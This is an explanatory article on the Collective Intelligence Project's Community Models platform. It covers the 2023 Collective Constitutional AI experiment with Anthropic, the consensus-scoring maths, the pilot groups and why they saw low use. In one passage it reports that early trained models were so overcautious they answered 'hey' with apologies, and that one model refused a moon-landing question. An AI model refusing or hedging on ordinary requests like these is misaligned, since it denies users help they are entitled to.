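# Community Models, the Collective Intelligence Project's platform for chatbots steered by a group's own rules

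## What is Community Models, and where did it come from?

Community Models is an open-source web platform where members of a group write rules for an AI chatbot together and then talk to the chatbot, which follows those rules. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a US nonprofit, began building it in 2024. Members propose rules in plain language, for example that the AI should respect local cultural norms, and vote on each other's proposals. The rules that win support across the group's factions become the group's "constitution", a written list of principles for the AI. When someone asks the chatbot a question, the software drafts an answer, compares it with the constitution and revises it before showing it to the user. The fullest account of the design is CIP's November 2025 blog post *Community Models*, in which CIP calls the platform a working prototype and invites others to experiment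 with the code.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wanted to give groups a way to steer the chatbots they use. The company that makes a chatbot decides how it behaves for everyone, and a single user can adjust its answers by giving it instructions. People who share a language, a profession or a difficult situation have no comparable way to decide together how their shared chatbot should behave. In its *2024 Annual Report*, CIP predicted that the market would provide AI for individuals, companies and states, and asked who would enable groups to steer it. CIP placed community input midway between a chatbot fitted to one person and one fitted to the average of everybody.

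Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded part of the complaint in its 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI*. It acknowledged that developers had an outsized role in choosing their models' values, since its own employees had written Claude's constitution. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by the blogger Belshaw, objects that Claude's constitution is a set of private, top-down norms with no social contract behind it. A small community's constitution would have a better claim to legitimacy only if the community had a fair way of writing it, and CIP had spent most of 2023 testing procedures for doing so.

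### CIP, Polis and Constitutional AI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) dates from late 2022. Saffron Huang, one of its founders, wrote about generative AI and democracy on its blog that December. In CIP's launch announcement, Huang, Divya Siddarth and Jasmine Wang described an incubator for new ways of governing powerful technologies and said they would prioritize pilots over papers. A 2024 TIME profile names only Siddarth and Huang as founders. Grants fund all of CIP's work, according to *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (CIP, 2024), which lists the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network among the funders.

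CIP's main activity in 2023 was the Alignment Assembly, its name for a public process that gathers a group's views on how AI should behave or how to govern it. The first, in March, found points of agreement among delegates to the US State Department's Summit for Democracy. An August assembly with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs contributed to government policy on generative AI. In October, an assembly with OpenAI produced a ranked list of the risks from language models that most worried the US public. In each case, CIP gave its partner the group's views, and the partner decided what to do with them. But the result of the assembly that led to Community Models was used directly to train a model. That assembly relied on two existing tools.

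The first was Polis, an open-source online tool that governments, academics and media organisations have used to find out what large groups think. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Software then sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups, whatever their age, sex or income. An organiser can see which statements divide the groups and which win agreement in all of them.

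The other was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model critiques and ranks answers using the constitution, then trains on the results. To rank answers, a grader model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Training on many of these choices makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. CIP was interested in the written principles because, as it explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, if plain sentences could steer a model, the public could write them.

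### The 2023 experiment

CIP and Anthropic tried this in Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI), which they announced in October 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) give the full account in *Collective Constitutional AI*. All seven authors worked at either CIP or Anthropic, and Huang has since moved from CIP to Anthropic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biographical page, *Saffron Huang*, lists her as a research scientist at Anthropic and an adviser to CIP.

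The team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, with a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not let them balance it by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. The sample therefore represented Americans with some familiarity with generative AI rather than all US adults.

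Participants read on the website that their rules would be used to train an AI chatbot. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that no constitution could meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot has no means of doing. It reworded and kept some clumsy statements. Moderation left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted.

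Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. The exceptions included two opposing statements, that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got into the constitution. The team selected the statements with the strongest support in both groups, stopping when they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's constitution contained. They then merged overlapping statements and rewrote them as instructions to a model, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

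Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles next to the company's own 58. By the team's count, the two lists shared roughly 50% of their concepts. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and included a principle about being adaptable to people with disabilities. It also tended to encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's list tended to forbid bad behaviour. Some of the public's principles gave a model very little guidance, such as one favouring the response with "the most good qualities" and another favouring the one that is "most worthwhile".

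To find out what difference the public's list made, Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small Claude model of the time, one on the public constitution and the other on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the underlying training data, human feedback, prompts, number of training steps and random seeds, so any difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions.

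The clearest difference was in social bias. The team used BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions tested, including age, disability, religion and socioeconomic status. The gap was especially large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principles on accessibility may explain it. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

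The public model and the standard model scored about the same on two tests of general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and understanding, the public model got 72.3% right and the standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%. A constitution from the public could have made the model less capable, but it did not on these tests.

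Human raters also talked to two models at a time and chose the answers they preferred. The team turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. For helpfulness, the public model scored 6 and the standard model 8, a difference well within the margin of error. For harmlessness, the public model scored 0 and the standard model 22, but it is unclear from the published scores which model the raters thought safer, or whether they saw a difference at all. Huang and colleagues label these scores "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, then interpret the gap as a sign that people found the standard model slightly more *helpful*. They call the difference only just significant, while Anthropic reports in its post that there was no significant difference.

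A public constitution did not make the model more politically representative either. Using OpinionQA, a test built from US opinion surveys, the team found that both models' answers resembled those of liberals more than those of conservatives. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every political group than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

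None of these tests measured whether a model obeyed its constitution, and the researchers say they had no direct way to measure that. Their evidence is a set of examples from prompts that two of the authors wrote to draw out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists hold that it was real, and the standard model refused to answer. That fits a constitution that values facts, but prompts chosen to reveal a contrast cannot show how often the contrast occurs. Anthropic also regretted using the same training prompts for both models, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

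These results are about small models from 2023, which much stronger ones have long since replaced. Their lasting value for CIP was in showing that a large group of strangers could produce a usable constitution and that a model trained on it still worked.

### From one experiment to a platform

The experiment had not produced a method that anyone else could use. Anthropic wrote that the team might not have managed the training without working very closely with the inventors of the training method. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, and the engineers had to rebalance the training data to fix this. A village cooperative or a group of journalists could not get that kind of help. Anthropic also owned the models, so other groups could not adapt them to their own rules.

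The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had hoped from the start that communities around the world would train models for their own cultures and needs. In its March 2024 roadmap, CIP said that depending on Constitutional AI's developers was an obstacle to this, called for sturdier, easier-to-run versions of the method, and reported that it was working on an open-source one.

Some early attempts survive on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and small applications. The Collective Intelligence Project's page there lists three demonstration chatbots: a general assistant, one for Swahili and one for Tamil. The site gives only relative dates for changes to the files, which place the work in about April and May 2024. Around April, the user saffr0n added a "constitution box" to a copy of the Tamil assistant, called *tamil-ai-assistant-constitution*. The last recorded changes to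 the project's *jacaranda-swahili-ai-assistant* translated the interface and fixed a fault in how the program handled the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Another account, aitamilnadu, made its own copy of the Tamil version, *tamil-ai-assistant*, and improved the translations. By early 2025, two of the project's three demos showed an error message and the third was inactive.

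The larger project was then called Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) promised that it would let any group align an AI to its own preferences. CIP began calling it Community Models in the third quarter of 2024. In its *CIP Q3 Update*, it said it now wanted to focus on groups that had a clear use for a chatbot and needed cheaper, easier ways to shape one. It argued that no single model could be perfectly aligned for everybody, and that a healthy supply of AI would include many models for different needs. CIP also introduced its founding engineer, James Padolsey, a software engineer who had worked at Facebook, Twitter and Stripe, and asked for partners to test the prototype.

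The platform's old name still appears in the code and in the Collective Intelligence Project's developer guide, *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI*. The guide also describes how a group uses the platform. Someone gives the community model a name, a goal and a few initial principles, then opens a poll in which members vote. The platform generates a constitution from the results, and the group can refine it and start chatting with the model.

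None of these steps involves training a model. CCAI had relied on fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights, and had needed Anthropic's engineers and computers to do it. The 2024 annual report still listed fine-tuning among the platform's purposes. By the November 2025 post, CIP was describing a lighter method called inference-time steering, in which an existing general-purpose model (the base model) receives the constitution as text and checks its answers against it while running, with its weights unchanged. This made the process cheap enough to offer to any group with a web browser, but it also meant that the 2023 results came from a different technique. CIP's *Community Model Library*, the platform's public list of chatbots, includes "Original CCAI", credited to a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United States, alongside entries from later communities.

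## How do a group's votes become a chatbot's behaviour?

### From a description to a constitution

A group begins by describing itself. In the platform's developer guide, *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asks an organiser to start with a name, a short description, a goal and a logo. One such group was the Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison sentences. According to its entry in CIP's library of chatbots, the group wanted a safe place to ask questions, because therapists who work for the parole department can repeat conversations to parole agents. Someone had already tried two typical questions on Claude and ChatGPT and found the answers as generic as the parole department's. The entry ends with an instruction to always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. It refers to the members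 as "they", so a helper may have written it for them.

After the poll, the platform generates a constitution, which the group can revise. The guide doesn't explain whether the organiser's starting principles also have to win the vote. It also mentions no second vote on the revised text, so members have to trust whoever edits it.

In the 2023 experiment, too, each change of wording could move the constitution away from what the public had said, so Huang and colleagues had three people merge overlapping statements independently and then settle their differences by consensus. A small community may have only one person to do this editing.

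### Finding the opinion groups

Between the poll and the constitution, the software has to identify the community's factions. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) adapted this step from Polis, as it explains in *OSCCAI Simulation*, a small program that demonstrates the method on simulated voters. In *Polis Analysis & Simulation*, an extension of that program, the programmer raykyri names the two techniques CIP's version uses, principal components analysis and k-means clustering. Polis uses the same two, and Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in detail how it applies them in their paper *Polis*.

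The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" counts as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. People rarely vote on everything, so many cells are empty. Polis fills each one with the average of other people's votes on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because their row would be nearly all averages, which would place them in the middle of the map whatever they thought.

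Principal components analysis turns the table into that map. In a poll with 50 statements, each voter's position consists of 50 numbers, too many to plot directly. The analysis finds the two directions in which voters differ most and uses them as the axes of a flat chart, so that people who voted alike land near each other. Because the filled-in averages still pull less active voters towards the centre, Polis moves each person outwards by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 is moved to twice their original distance from the centre.

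K-means clustering then divides the voters on the map into groups. The program places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each voter to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its voters, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. To avoid switching back and forth as votes arrive, it changes the number of groups only after the new number has come out best four times in a row.

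Polis never tries fewer than two groups, so it divides even a community with no real factions. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, warns in *Group Informed Consensus* that a statement's score can vary significantly depending on which groups the software finds.

### Scoring a statement

The score is group-aware consensus (GAC), which the Computational Democracy Project calls group informed consensus. For a statement s, it is the product of the agreement rates in all the opinion groups:

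GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. If one person is drawn at random from each group, GAC is the chance that they all agree. It ranges from 0, when at least one group has no members who agree, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees.

Suppose a community of 60 people splits into a group of 40 and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement 1 gets 38 "agree" votes from the larger group and 6 from the smaller one. Statement 2 gets 28 and 15.

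| | Larger group (40) | Smaller group (20) | Whole community | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 38 agree (95%) | 6 agree (30%) | 73% | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29 |
| Statement 2 | 28 agree (70%) | 15 agree (75%) | 72% | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53 |

Statement 1 leads by one vote in a simple count, but GAC puts Statement 2 far ahead because most of the smaller group did not agree with Statement 1. The product can never be higher than the lowest agreement rate, so near-unanimity among the 40 could not have lifted Statement 1 above 0.30. The Computational Democracy Project intended for a single small group united against a statement to be able to keep its score low, even if every other group supports it unanimously.

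Small and colleagues divide a statement's "agree" votes by all the votes the group cast on it, including passes. A member who passes because they don't understand the statement, or don't care about it, therefore lowers its score as much as one who disagrees.

Their formula also corrects for small numbers of votes. Polis estimates each group's agreement rate as (agree + 1)/(votes + 2), so a statement with no votes starts at one half and the program never divides by zero. In the example above, the correction changes the two scores only slightly, to 0.30 and 0.50. It has a much larger effect in a very small community. If two groups of three people all agree with a statement, each group's rate is 4/5 and the score is 0.64 instead of 1.

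### How high is high enough?

A score only ranks the statements, so someone still has to decide how many go into the constitution. Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) set the cut-off at a GAC of 0.723 so that the public's list would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off. They matched Anthropic's number to make the comparison between the two models fair and to lower the risk that the training would fail.

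The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the public's statements fell below the cut-off. Both statements in the example above would have scored well below it.

With two opinion groups, as in CCAI, a statement reaches 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees with it. Each additional group multiplies the score by another number below 1, so a statement needs more support in each group to reach the same score. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. The software could therefore exclude a statement from the constitution by dividing the same voters into more groups, even if nobody changed their vote.

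The small-number correction raises the requirement again. The table shows what CCAI's cut-off would require for each number of groups Polis can find. The last two columns assume that all the groups are the same size, everyone agrees, and the software uses Polis's corrected estimate.

| Opinion groups | Agreement needed in each group | Smallest group that can pass a unanimous statement | Smallest community |
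|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 5 people | 10 people |
| 3 | 90% | 8 people | 24 people |
| 4 | 92% | 11 people | 44 people |
| 5 | 94% | 14 people | 70 people |

CCAI had about 1,000 participants, so the correction made little difference there. Using CCAI's cut-off in a community of nine could leave it with an empty constitution, no matter how much its members agreed.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hasn't given a cut-off for how much support a statement needs in its descriptions of Community Models. CIP wrote in its November 2025 post that a principle needs "high support across every group" and that a statement will fail if one group strongly dissents. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that statements have to reach "a certain threshold of consensus". The developer guide mentions a scheduled job that updates the GAC scores, but no threshold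 and no correction for small groups.

Whether CIP's promise to minorities holds depends on the missing cut-off, so a community needs to know it as well as the formula. At a cut-off of 0.723, a statement fails if agreement in any one group is below 72.3%, because the other groups' rates cannot make up the difference. At 0.40, a statement that 55% of one group rejects could still pass if agreement in the other groups were high enough.

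Even with a high cut-off, groups of unequal size cause a problem. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) consider 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them approve. If 60% of each group approves, the score is 0.36. If all 30 members of the smaller group approve but only 30 of the larger group do, the score rises to 0.43, although most of the larger group doesn't support the statement. For a fixed number of supporters, the product is highest when equal *numbers* come from each group, or as near to that as the group sizes allow. Remesh, another platform for large discussions, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so the even split scores higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.43 for the uneven one.

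The same effect can decide whether a statement passes CCAI's cut-off. Suppose a statement has 82 supporters across the same two groups. If 57 are in the group of 70 and 25 are in the group of 30, it scores 0.68 and fails. If 52 are in the group of 70 and the other 30 are the whole of the smaller group, it scores 0.74 and passes.

Blair and colleagues mainly object that Polis divides people in only one way. A community might split by religion on some matters and by age on others, but Polis will protect only the groups in its single division. They propose using every statement in turn to divide the voters into those who approve it and those who don't, then averaging a statement's scores across all those divisions. In one version, a statement scores well if the people who approve it disagree with each other about many other things. In tests on real votes, their measures were also much less sensitive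 than Polis's to missing votes. That would help a community whose members answer only a few questions, and CIP could adopt such a measure without changing how people vote.

### From the constitution to an answer

When the constitution is ready, the chatbot consults it for every question. CIP's November 2025 post divides the work into four steps.

Here is an invented example of all four, based on a question that someone tried on Claude and ChatGPT for the Second Life Project. A man on life parole in San Francisco asks what to do about a drink-driving charge. In this example, the group's constitution contains the principle "Always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer."

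1. The model reads the question together with the constitution and notes that the principle about lawyers applies.
2. It drafts an answer, which advises the man to be honest and to call his parole officer straight away.
3. It compares the draft with the constitution and finds that the advice conflicts with the principle.
4. It rewrites the answer. The new version tells him to speak to a lawyer first and to ask the lawyer how and when he must report the charge.

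The man sees only the last version. The first draft gave ordinary, sensible-sounding advice, which the group had found unhelpful. The example shows how the process is meant to work, but a real model could miss the conflict in the third step.

A model trained with Constitutional AI, like CCAI's, doesn't need the constitution's text when it answers, because training has already changed how it responds. In Community Models, the constitution affects an answer only because the software supplies that text to the model.

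The main advantage for a community is that it can change its rules easily. The chatbot can use a new principle the same day members add it, while a model like CCAI's would need another round of training. The Collective Intelligence Project's public library shows version numbers from 1 to 5, with Second Life's chatbot at version 3. The principles can also be worded more simply, because a program that checks one draft at a time can work with a plain rule, whereas CCAI needed the form "Choose the response that…".

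For each question, the model has to read the community's constitution and write a draft and an assessment as well as the final answer, so the user waits longer and whoever runs the chatbot pays for more text. The base model also keeps the behaviour its maker trained into it. If that model is Claude, the community's principles are added to Anthropic's constitution and do not replace it. A group could vote for answers that Claude's training leads it to refuse to give, but the vote alone would probably not produce them.

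### What "model" means here

The base model appears to be Claude. To run the platform, a developer needs a key for Anthropic's paid service, and the Collective Intelligence Project's guide lists no key for any other maker of language models. According to a note at the top of the guide, AI generated 30% of it and it isn't "canonical", but a developer would quickly notice if the list of required keys were wrong.

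CIP could switch to another base model. The platform communicates with Claude through xmllm, software written by James Padolsey, CIP's founding engineer. In *xmllm*, Padolsey (posting as padolsey) explains that the software also works with OpenAI's models and with open ones such as Llama and Qwen, and lets developers name backups in case their preferred model fails. It can feed the result of one prompt into the next, which suits a process of drafting and checking, although CIP hasn't said whether each of the four steps uses a separate prompt. A community that wanted independence from Anthropic could therefore run the open-source code with an open model on its own computers, if it had someone with the skills.

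That choice also affects privacy. Divya Siddarth, CIP's executive director, said on Computer Says Maybe that conversations remain private and that "it's just the steering that is collective". Other members of the Second Life Project do not automatically see what someone asks about parole. But when the base model runs on Anthropic's service, the question still goes to Anthropic's computers.

In the same interview, Siddarth said that CIP had worked with communities around the world to "fine tune their own models". She added that CIP had built on open source and fine-tuned an existing model, whose name is garbled as "CLO" in the automatic transcript. Taken literally, this means that CIP changed a model's weights for each group, which would fit the mention of fine-tuning in CIP's 2024 annual report.

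The other sources, however, suggest that CIP did not train separate models. Neither its later post nor the developer guide includes a training step for the platform, and Agnew described none in the podcast. CIP would probably have released any such models on Hugging Face, the site where it kept its early demonstrations, but in early 2025 its page there said "None public yet" under "models".

CIP may have fine-tuned some models in private, or Siddarth may have used "fine tune" to mean "adjust". Either way, the published platform gives a group a constitution and a program that applies it to somebody else's model. The 22 chatbots in the library can all use the same base model without separate training, each with a different constitution supplied as text.

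## Who used it, and what happened?

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) tried Community Models with several partner groups and reported on three of them on 18 November 2025. The three groups were technology journalists in Sri Lanka, social media influencers in Nigeria, and people in the United States returning from long prison sentences. Each group finished a constitution and got a working chatbot, but participants often made little use of it afterwards.

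### Sri Lanka and Nigeria

The Sri Lankan journalists, who cover technology policy debates, wanted a chatbot that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain what AI policies meant for different sectors of Sri Lankan society. Their constitution emphasised knowing about local government, protecting data in line with Sri Lankan law, and using local examples to explain complicated technology.

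Principles like these depend heavily on the base model. An instruction to respect Sri Lankan data law won't teach that law to a model that knows little about it. CIP hasn't reported how well the journalists' chatbot worked in any of the three languages, but it helped test other AI systems on practical civic questions before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. *Democracy and AI* (2025), CIP's review of the year, reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the testers had explicitly supplied local context. A constitution, like that context, reaches the base model as extra text, so the journalists' chatbot could have had the same problem.

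The Nigerian group was a network of creators who post on Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter about subjects from fashion to social impact. They wanted help with the ethics of their work, especially data privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. The chatbot was supposed to warn them when they were close to an ethical red line, respect Nigeria's many cultural and religious norms, and recommend local, community-driven solutions before suggesting outside intervention.

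### The Second Life Project

The Second Life Project had the most specific needs of the three groups, and its earlier history helps explain them. Around 2020, one of its organisers described the community in a prize application, published as MIT Solve's *The Second Life Project*. The group had two resident-run houses in San Francisco, where people who had served life sentences lived with people who had never been in prison. The wider community had about 150 members. About 50 of them had been in prison, and almost all of those were still on parole.

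Members on parole could be sent back to prison for ordinary mistakes such as drinking alcohol, so the houses were sober. One founding member, who had served 22 years, was free for a year before returning to prison for breaking parole conditions. Members could not talk freely about such problems in therapy because all their therapists had required them to waive some confidentiality. The organiser proposed hiring people trained in both law and therapy, so that lawyer-client privilege would protect what members told them.

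The chatbot was another attempt to give them somewhere to ask questions. According to its entry in the Collective Intelligence Project's library, the group also wanted a place to ask about pronouns and gender without offending anyone, since ideas about both had changed while members were in prison. It wanted advice that took account of post-incarceration syndrome (the lasting psychological effects of imprisonment), extreme isolation, and "skin hunger", a painful lack of touch.

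Someone tried two prompts on Claude and ChatGPT. One was the question about a drink-driving charge. In the other, a person on parole in San Francisco after a life sentence asked for advice on how to reintegrate. The group found both chatbots' answers "boiler plate", but its entry doesn't include the answers or the model versions. CIP was already working with the group in 2024, so the models were probably much weaker than today's.

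Standard advice on the drink-driving question could do harm. For someone whose parole forbids alcohol, the drinking itself may be a violation, whatever happens in court. Calling the parole officer first could mean admitting to it before getting legal advice. This would explain the group's rule about contacting a lawyer first. The group's constitution also emphasised understanding how parole officers work and taking a trauma-informed approach, which allows for the effects of past trauma.

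CIP suggests that a panel of outside experts would have been unlikely to think of the rule about lawyers, but this is doubtful. A parole lawyer would probably have suggested it at once, and the organiser who wrote the prize application was friends with several. CIP didn't ask a panel of experts to write a constitution for comparison. The evidence supports the smaller claim that people close to the problem spotted a danger that two general-purpose chatbots had missed.

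It is also unclear whether the rule came from a vote. It appears in the group's goal statement, which an organiser writes before the poll opens. CIP's Zarinah Agnew told Computer Says Maybe that the models for former prisoners and similar communities relied on the personal wisdom of community leaders. So the rule, which is the best example of what a community can contribute, may have come from one or two well-informed people.

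CIP had unusually good access to this kind of knowledge. Agnew, who joined in June 2024 to lead its partnerships, had earlier organised a shared house called Sigil, where half the residents had been in prison, according to Laurenson's *Zarinah Agnew*. Laurenson doesn't mention the Second Life Project, but someone with Agnew's experience would know which questions to ask its members. A group without such a contact might find it harder to turn its needs into rules.

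### The public library

Other groups and individuals made chatbots with the platform. On 10 November 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project's public library listed 22 chatbots, including the three pilots and the one based on the 2023 experiment with Anthropic. An entry shows that somebody published a chatbot, but not that a group voted on its rules or that anyone used it.

Several entries belong to CIP or its funders. CIP made one to find out where its staff agreed and whether their constitution would "produce reliably CIP-like responses". Google's Jigsaw team and a team at the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation have entries, and both helped to fund CIP in 2024. Fast Forward, which supports technology nonprofits, also has one. It funded CIP in 2025.

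Some of the rest are plainly experiments. A student or teacher made one for a university class in spring 2025, and OpenMined, a group working on privacy in machine learning, gave the goal of its chatbot as "Learning about community models!" Three are artistic. One is named after the poet June Jordan and gives advice in poetic form, and the other two draw on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch. The Lynch chatbot, meant to make life "a bit more surreal", has reached version 5, the highest in the library. The Sri Lankan and Nigerian chatbots are at version 2.

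The remaining entries include an interfaith group, which wanted a chatbot with no hierarchy between belief systems, and The Way Up, an online business community in Morocco. The Way Up's goals include reducing "churn" and increasing loyalty, which sound more like the wishes of the people who run the community than of its members.

The library had 20 entries in a copy from 27 May 2026. The November copy has three entries that the earlier one lacks: a group of neighbourhood leaders, a club for people who build things with AI, and one whose description is only a web address. This suggests that strangers were still finding the platform in 2026, although the copies come from different addresses for the site and may have always differed.

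In its 2024 annual report, the Collective Intelligence Project named six partners for its planned projects, but only three of them appear in the library.

| Partner named in 2024 | Planned purpose | In the library in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Second Life Project | A safe, informed chatbot for people leaving prison | Yes |
| Equiano Institute | Research and public input on AI in Africa | Yes |
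| Civis | Public engagement and policy feedback in India | Yes |
| Grandmothers' Collective | Preserving the wisdom of elders around the world | No |
| ITS Rio | Adapting models to Brazil | No |
| Youth Ki Awaaz | Youth engagement, media and activism in India | No |

The missing partners may still have done some work. CIP's Divya Siddarth told Computer Says Maybe about working with the Grandmothers' Collective and the Bhutan AI Society, neither of which is in the library. Those groups may have stopped before they had a chatbot, or kept it private. CIP had also planned to survey representative samples of people around the world and build chatbots from the results, but the library's only entry based on such a sample is the American one from 2023.

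Of the six, only the Second Life Project became one of the three pilots that CIP reported in detail. CIP hasn't explained how it chose the three, so they may not be typical of the groups that tried the platform.

### Why didn't members use their chatbots more?

The Collective Intelligence Project describes "limited ongoing use" of the pilot chatbots but doesn't give the number of participants, votes or conversations for any of them, so it's unclear how many people used them or for how long. CIP and Anthropic did publish the number of participants, statements and votes for the 2023 experiment.

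CIP's main explanation is that it had asked groups to build personal chatbots, which people use for their own tasks. Someone who wants a different kind of answer can ask for it, and the leading models have become good at adapting to individual users. Most people also use AI alone. CIP writes that a chatbot shaped by the community sounds attractive until it feels less useful than asking ChatGPT. Agnew likewise said on the podcast that people were "defaulting to a personal LLM, not a collective LLM".

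CIP also blames distribution, meaning how a tool reaches its intended users. Groups were enthusiastic about writing constitutions, but there was no clear plan for making the finished chatbot part of their lives. CIP cites research that found the strongest predictor of whether people adopt a new technology is whether they think it will be useful to them. It adds that people tend to come up with abstract values before concrete needs, so a group could end up with a chatbot that solves no particular problem.

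The claim that anyone can get a good answer through prompting conflicts with some of CIP's other evidence. Agnew said on the podcast that the ability to write good prompts was already a "giant" source of inequality between users. In the Second Life test, both prompts mentioned parole and San Francisco, but the answers were still generic. In the Sri Lankan election test, adding local context often didn't help either.

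A person also has to know what to ask for. Someone who already knows to call a lawyer before his parole officer can tell ChatGPT to keep that in mind, but he hardly needs the advice. The rule helps people who don't know it, and for them the community's chatbot could be much better than a general one. Its main problem would be that they had never heard of it or didn't think of it when they needed it.

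CIP's explanations suggest different remedies. If general chatbots met members' needs, promoting the community's version would achieve little. If members found it useful but forgot about it, a reminder at house meetings or a link in a group chat might have been enough. CIP hasn't reported trying either reminder or systematically asking members why they stopped using it.

How often people use a chatbot like Second Life's might also be a poor measure of its success. People rarely face a drink-driving charge, and one good answer when they do could matter more than months of casual conversation. But CIP hasn't reported any member getting such an answer and acting on it.

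### Schools, hospitals and courts

CIP concluded that groups should write rules for AI systems that make decisions about a whole community. Its examples are a school district that introduces AI tutors for thousands of students, a hospital that uses AI to help decide which patients to treat first, and a state court that adopts legal AI tools to manage its cases. A patient can influence how the hospital's system ranks patients only through the rules that apply to everyone, not by writing a better prompt.

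This is a good argument for giving patients, students and defendants a say, but CIP hasn't shown that Community Models would give them one. It writes that "in our experiments" collective governance was most useful at institutional scale, yet it describes no experiment in an institution. All three reported pilots were personal chatbots, and CIP calls the prototype one for personal assistants. CIP inferred from the disappointing results that the method might do better in institutions.

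The Civis chatbot in the library comes closest to institutional use. It is meant to assess draft policy documents and give feedback as part of a consultation. CIP hasn't published any results from it. Civis also has much less power than a tool that decides which patients see a doctor first, since it only comments on drafts.

A school would solve the problem of low use by requiring its students to use the AI tutor. But it would also lose a useful warning, because students couldn't ignore a bad tutor the way members of the pilot groups could ignore a chatbot that wasn't worth their time.

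It would also have to decide who gets to vote. A commenter on CIP's post, who linked to a maths education project called XtraMath, pointed out that students and teachers would be the main users of AI in schools but many other people had a stake in it. In a poll of 1,000 parents and 50 teachers, the platform would not automatically protect the teachers, because they might not form their own opinion group. If their votes were divided among larger groups of parents, a rule that most teachers opposed could still pass.

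Finally, the school or hospital would have to agree to follow the result. None of the pilot groups had to persuade a hospital board or a judge to accept its constitution. The XtraMath reader offered to contribute and planned to look at the code, but CIP hasn't announced a trial in a school, hospital or court.

### What became of the project

CIP was focused mostly on other work by the time it published its findings. On the podcast, apparently recorded in mid-2025, Agnew was already using the past tense to explain how Community Models "worked". CIP's review of 2025, published five weeks after the November post, doesn't mention the platform.

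The chatbots remained available. The page for the former prisoners' chatbot, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Second Life*, was still online on 16 December 2025, and the library was still online in November 2026. But the Project's blog archive, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists no later post with Community Models in its title.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) devoted most of its 2025 review to two other projects, Global Dialogues and Weval. Through Global Dialogues, CIP asks people around the world what they want from AI. It held six rounds that year, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Weval is a platform where academics, civil society groups and experts without technical training can write tests for AI models. According to Agnew, CIP connects the two by using the public's views from Global Dialogues as the standard for evaluating models.

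In a Weval project that closely resembles the 2023 experiment, CIP brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups. The criteria became a test that anyone could apply to any company's model, rather than part of one model's training.

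CIP also ran evaluations in some of the fields it had proposed for Community Models. Samiksha, a project with Microsoft Research and the Indian data company Karya, tests models on healthcare, education, law and agriculture. It has collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human assessments of the answers. Karya's workers are paid for each task, so the project doesn't depend on volunteers finding the result useful. In January 2026, CIP announced in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that it would launch Samiksha at that summit, along with benchmarks made with Anthropic.

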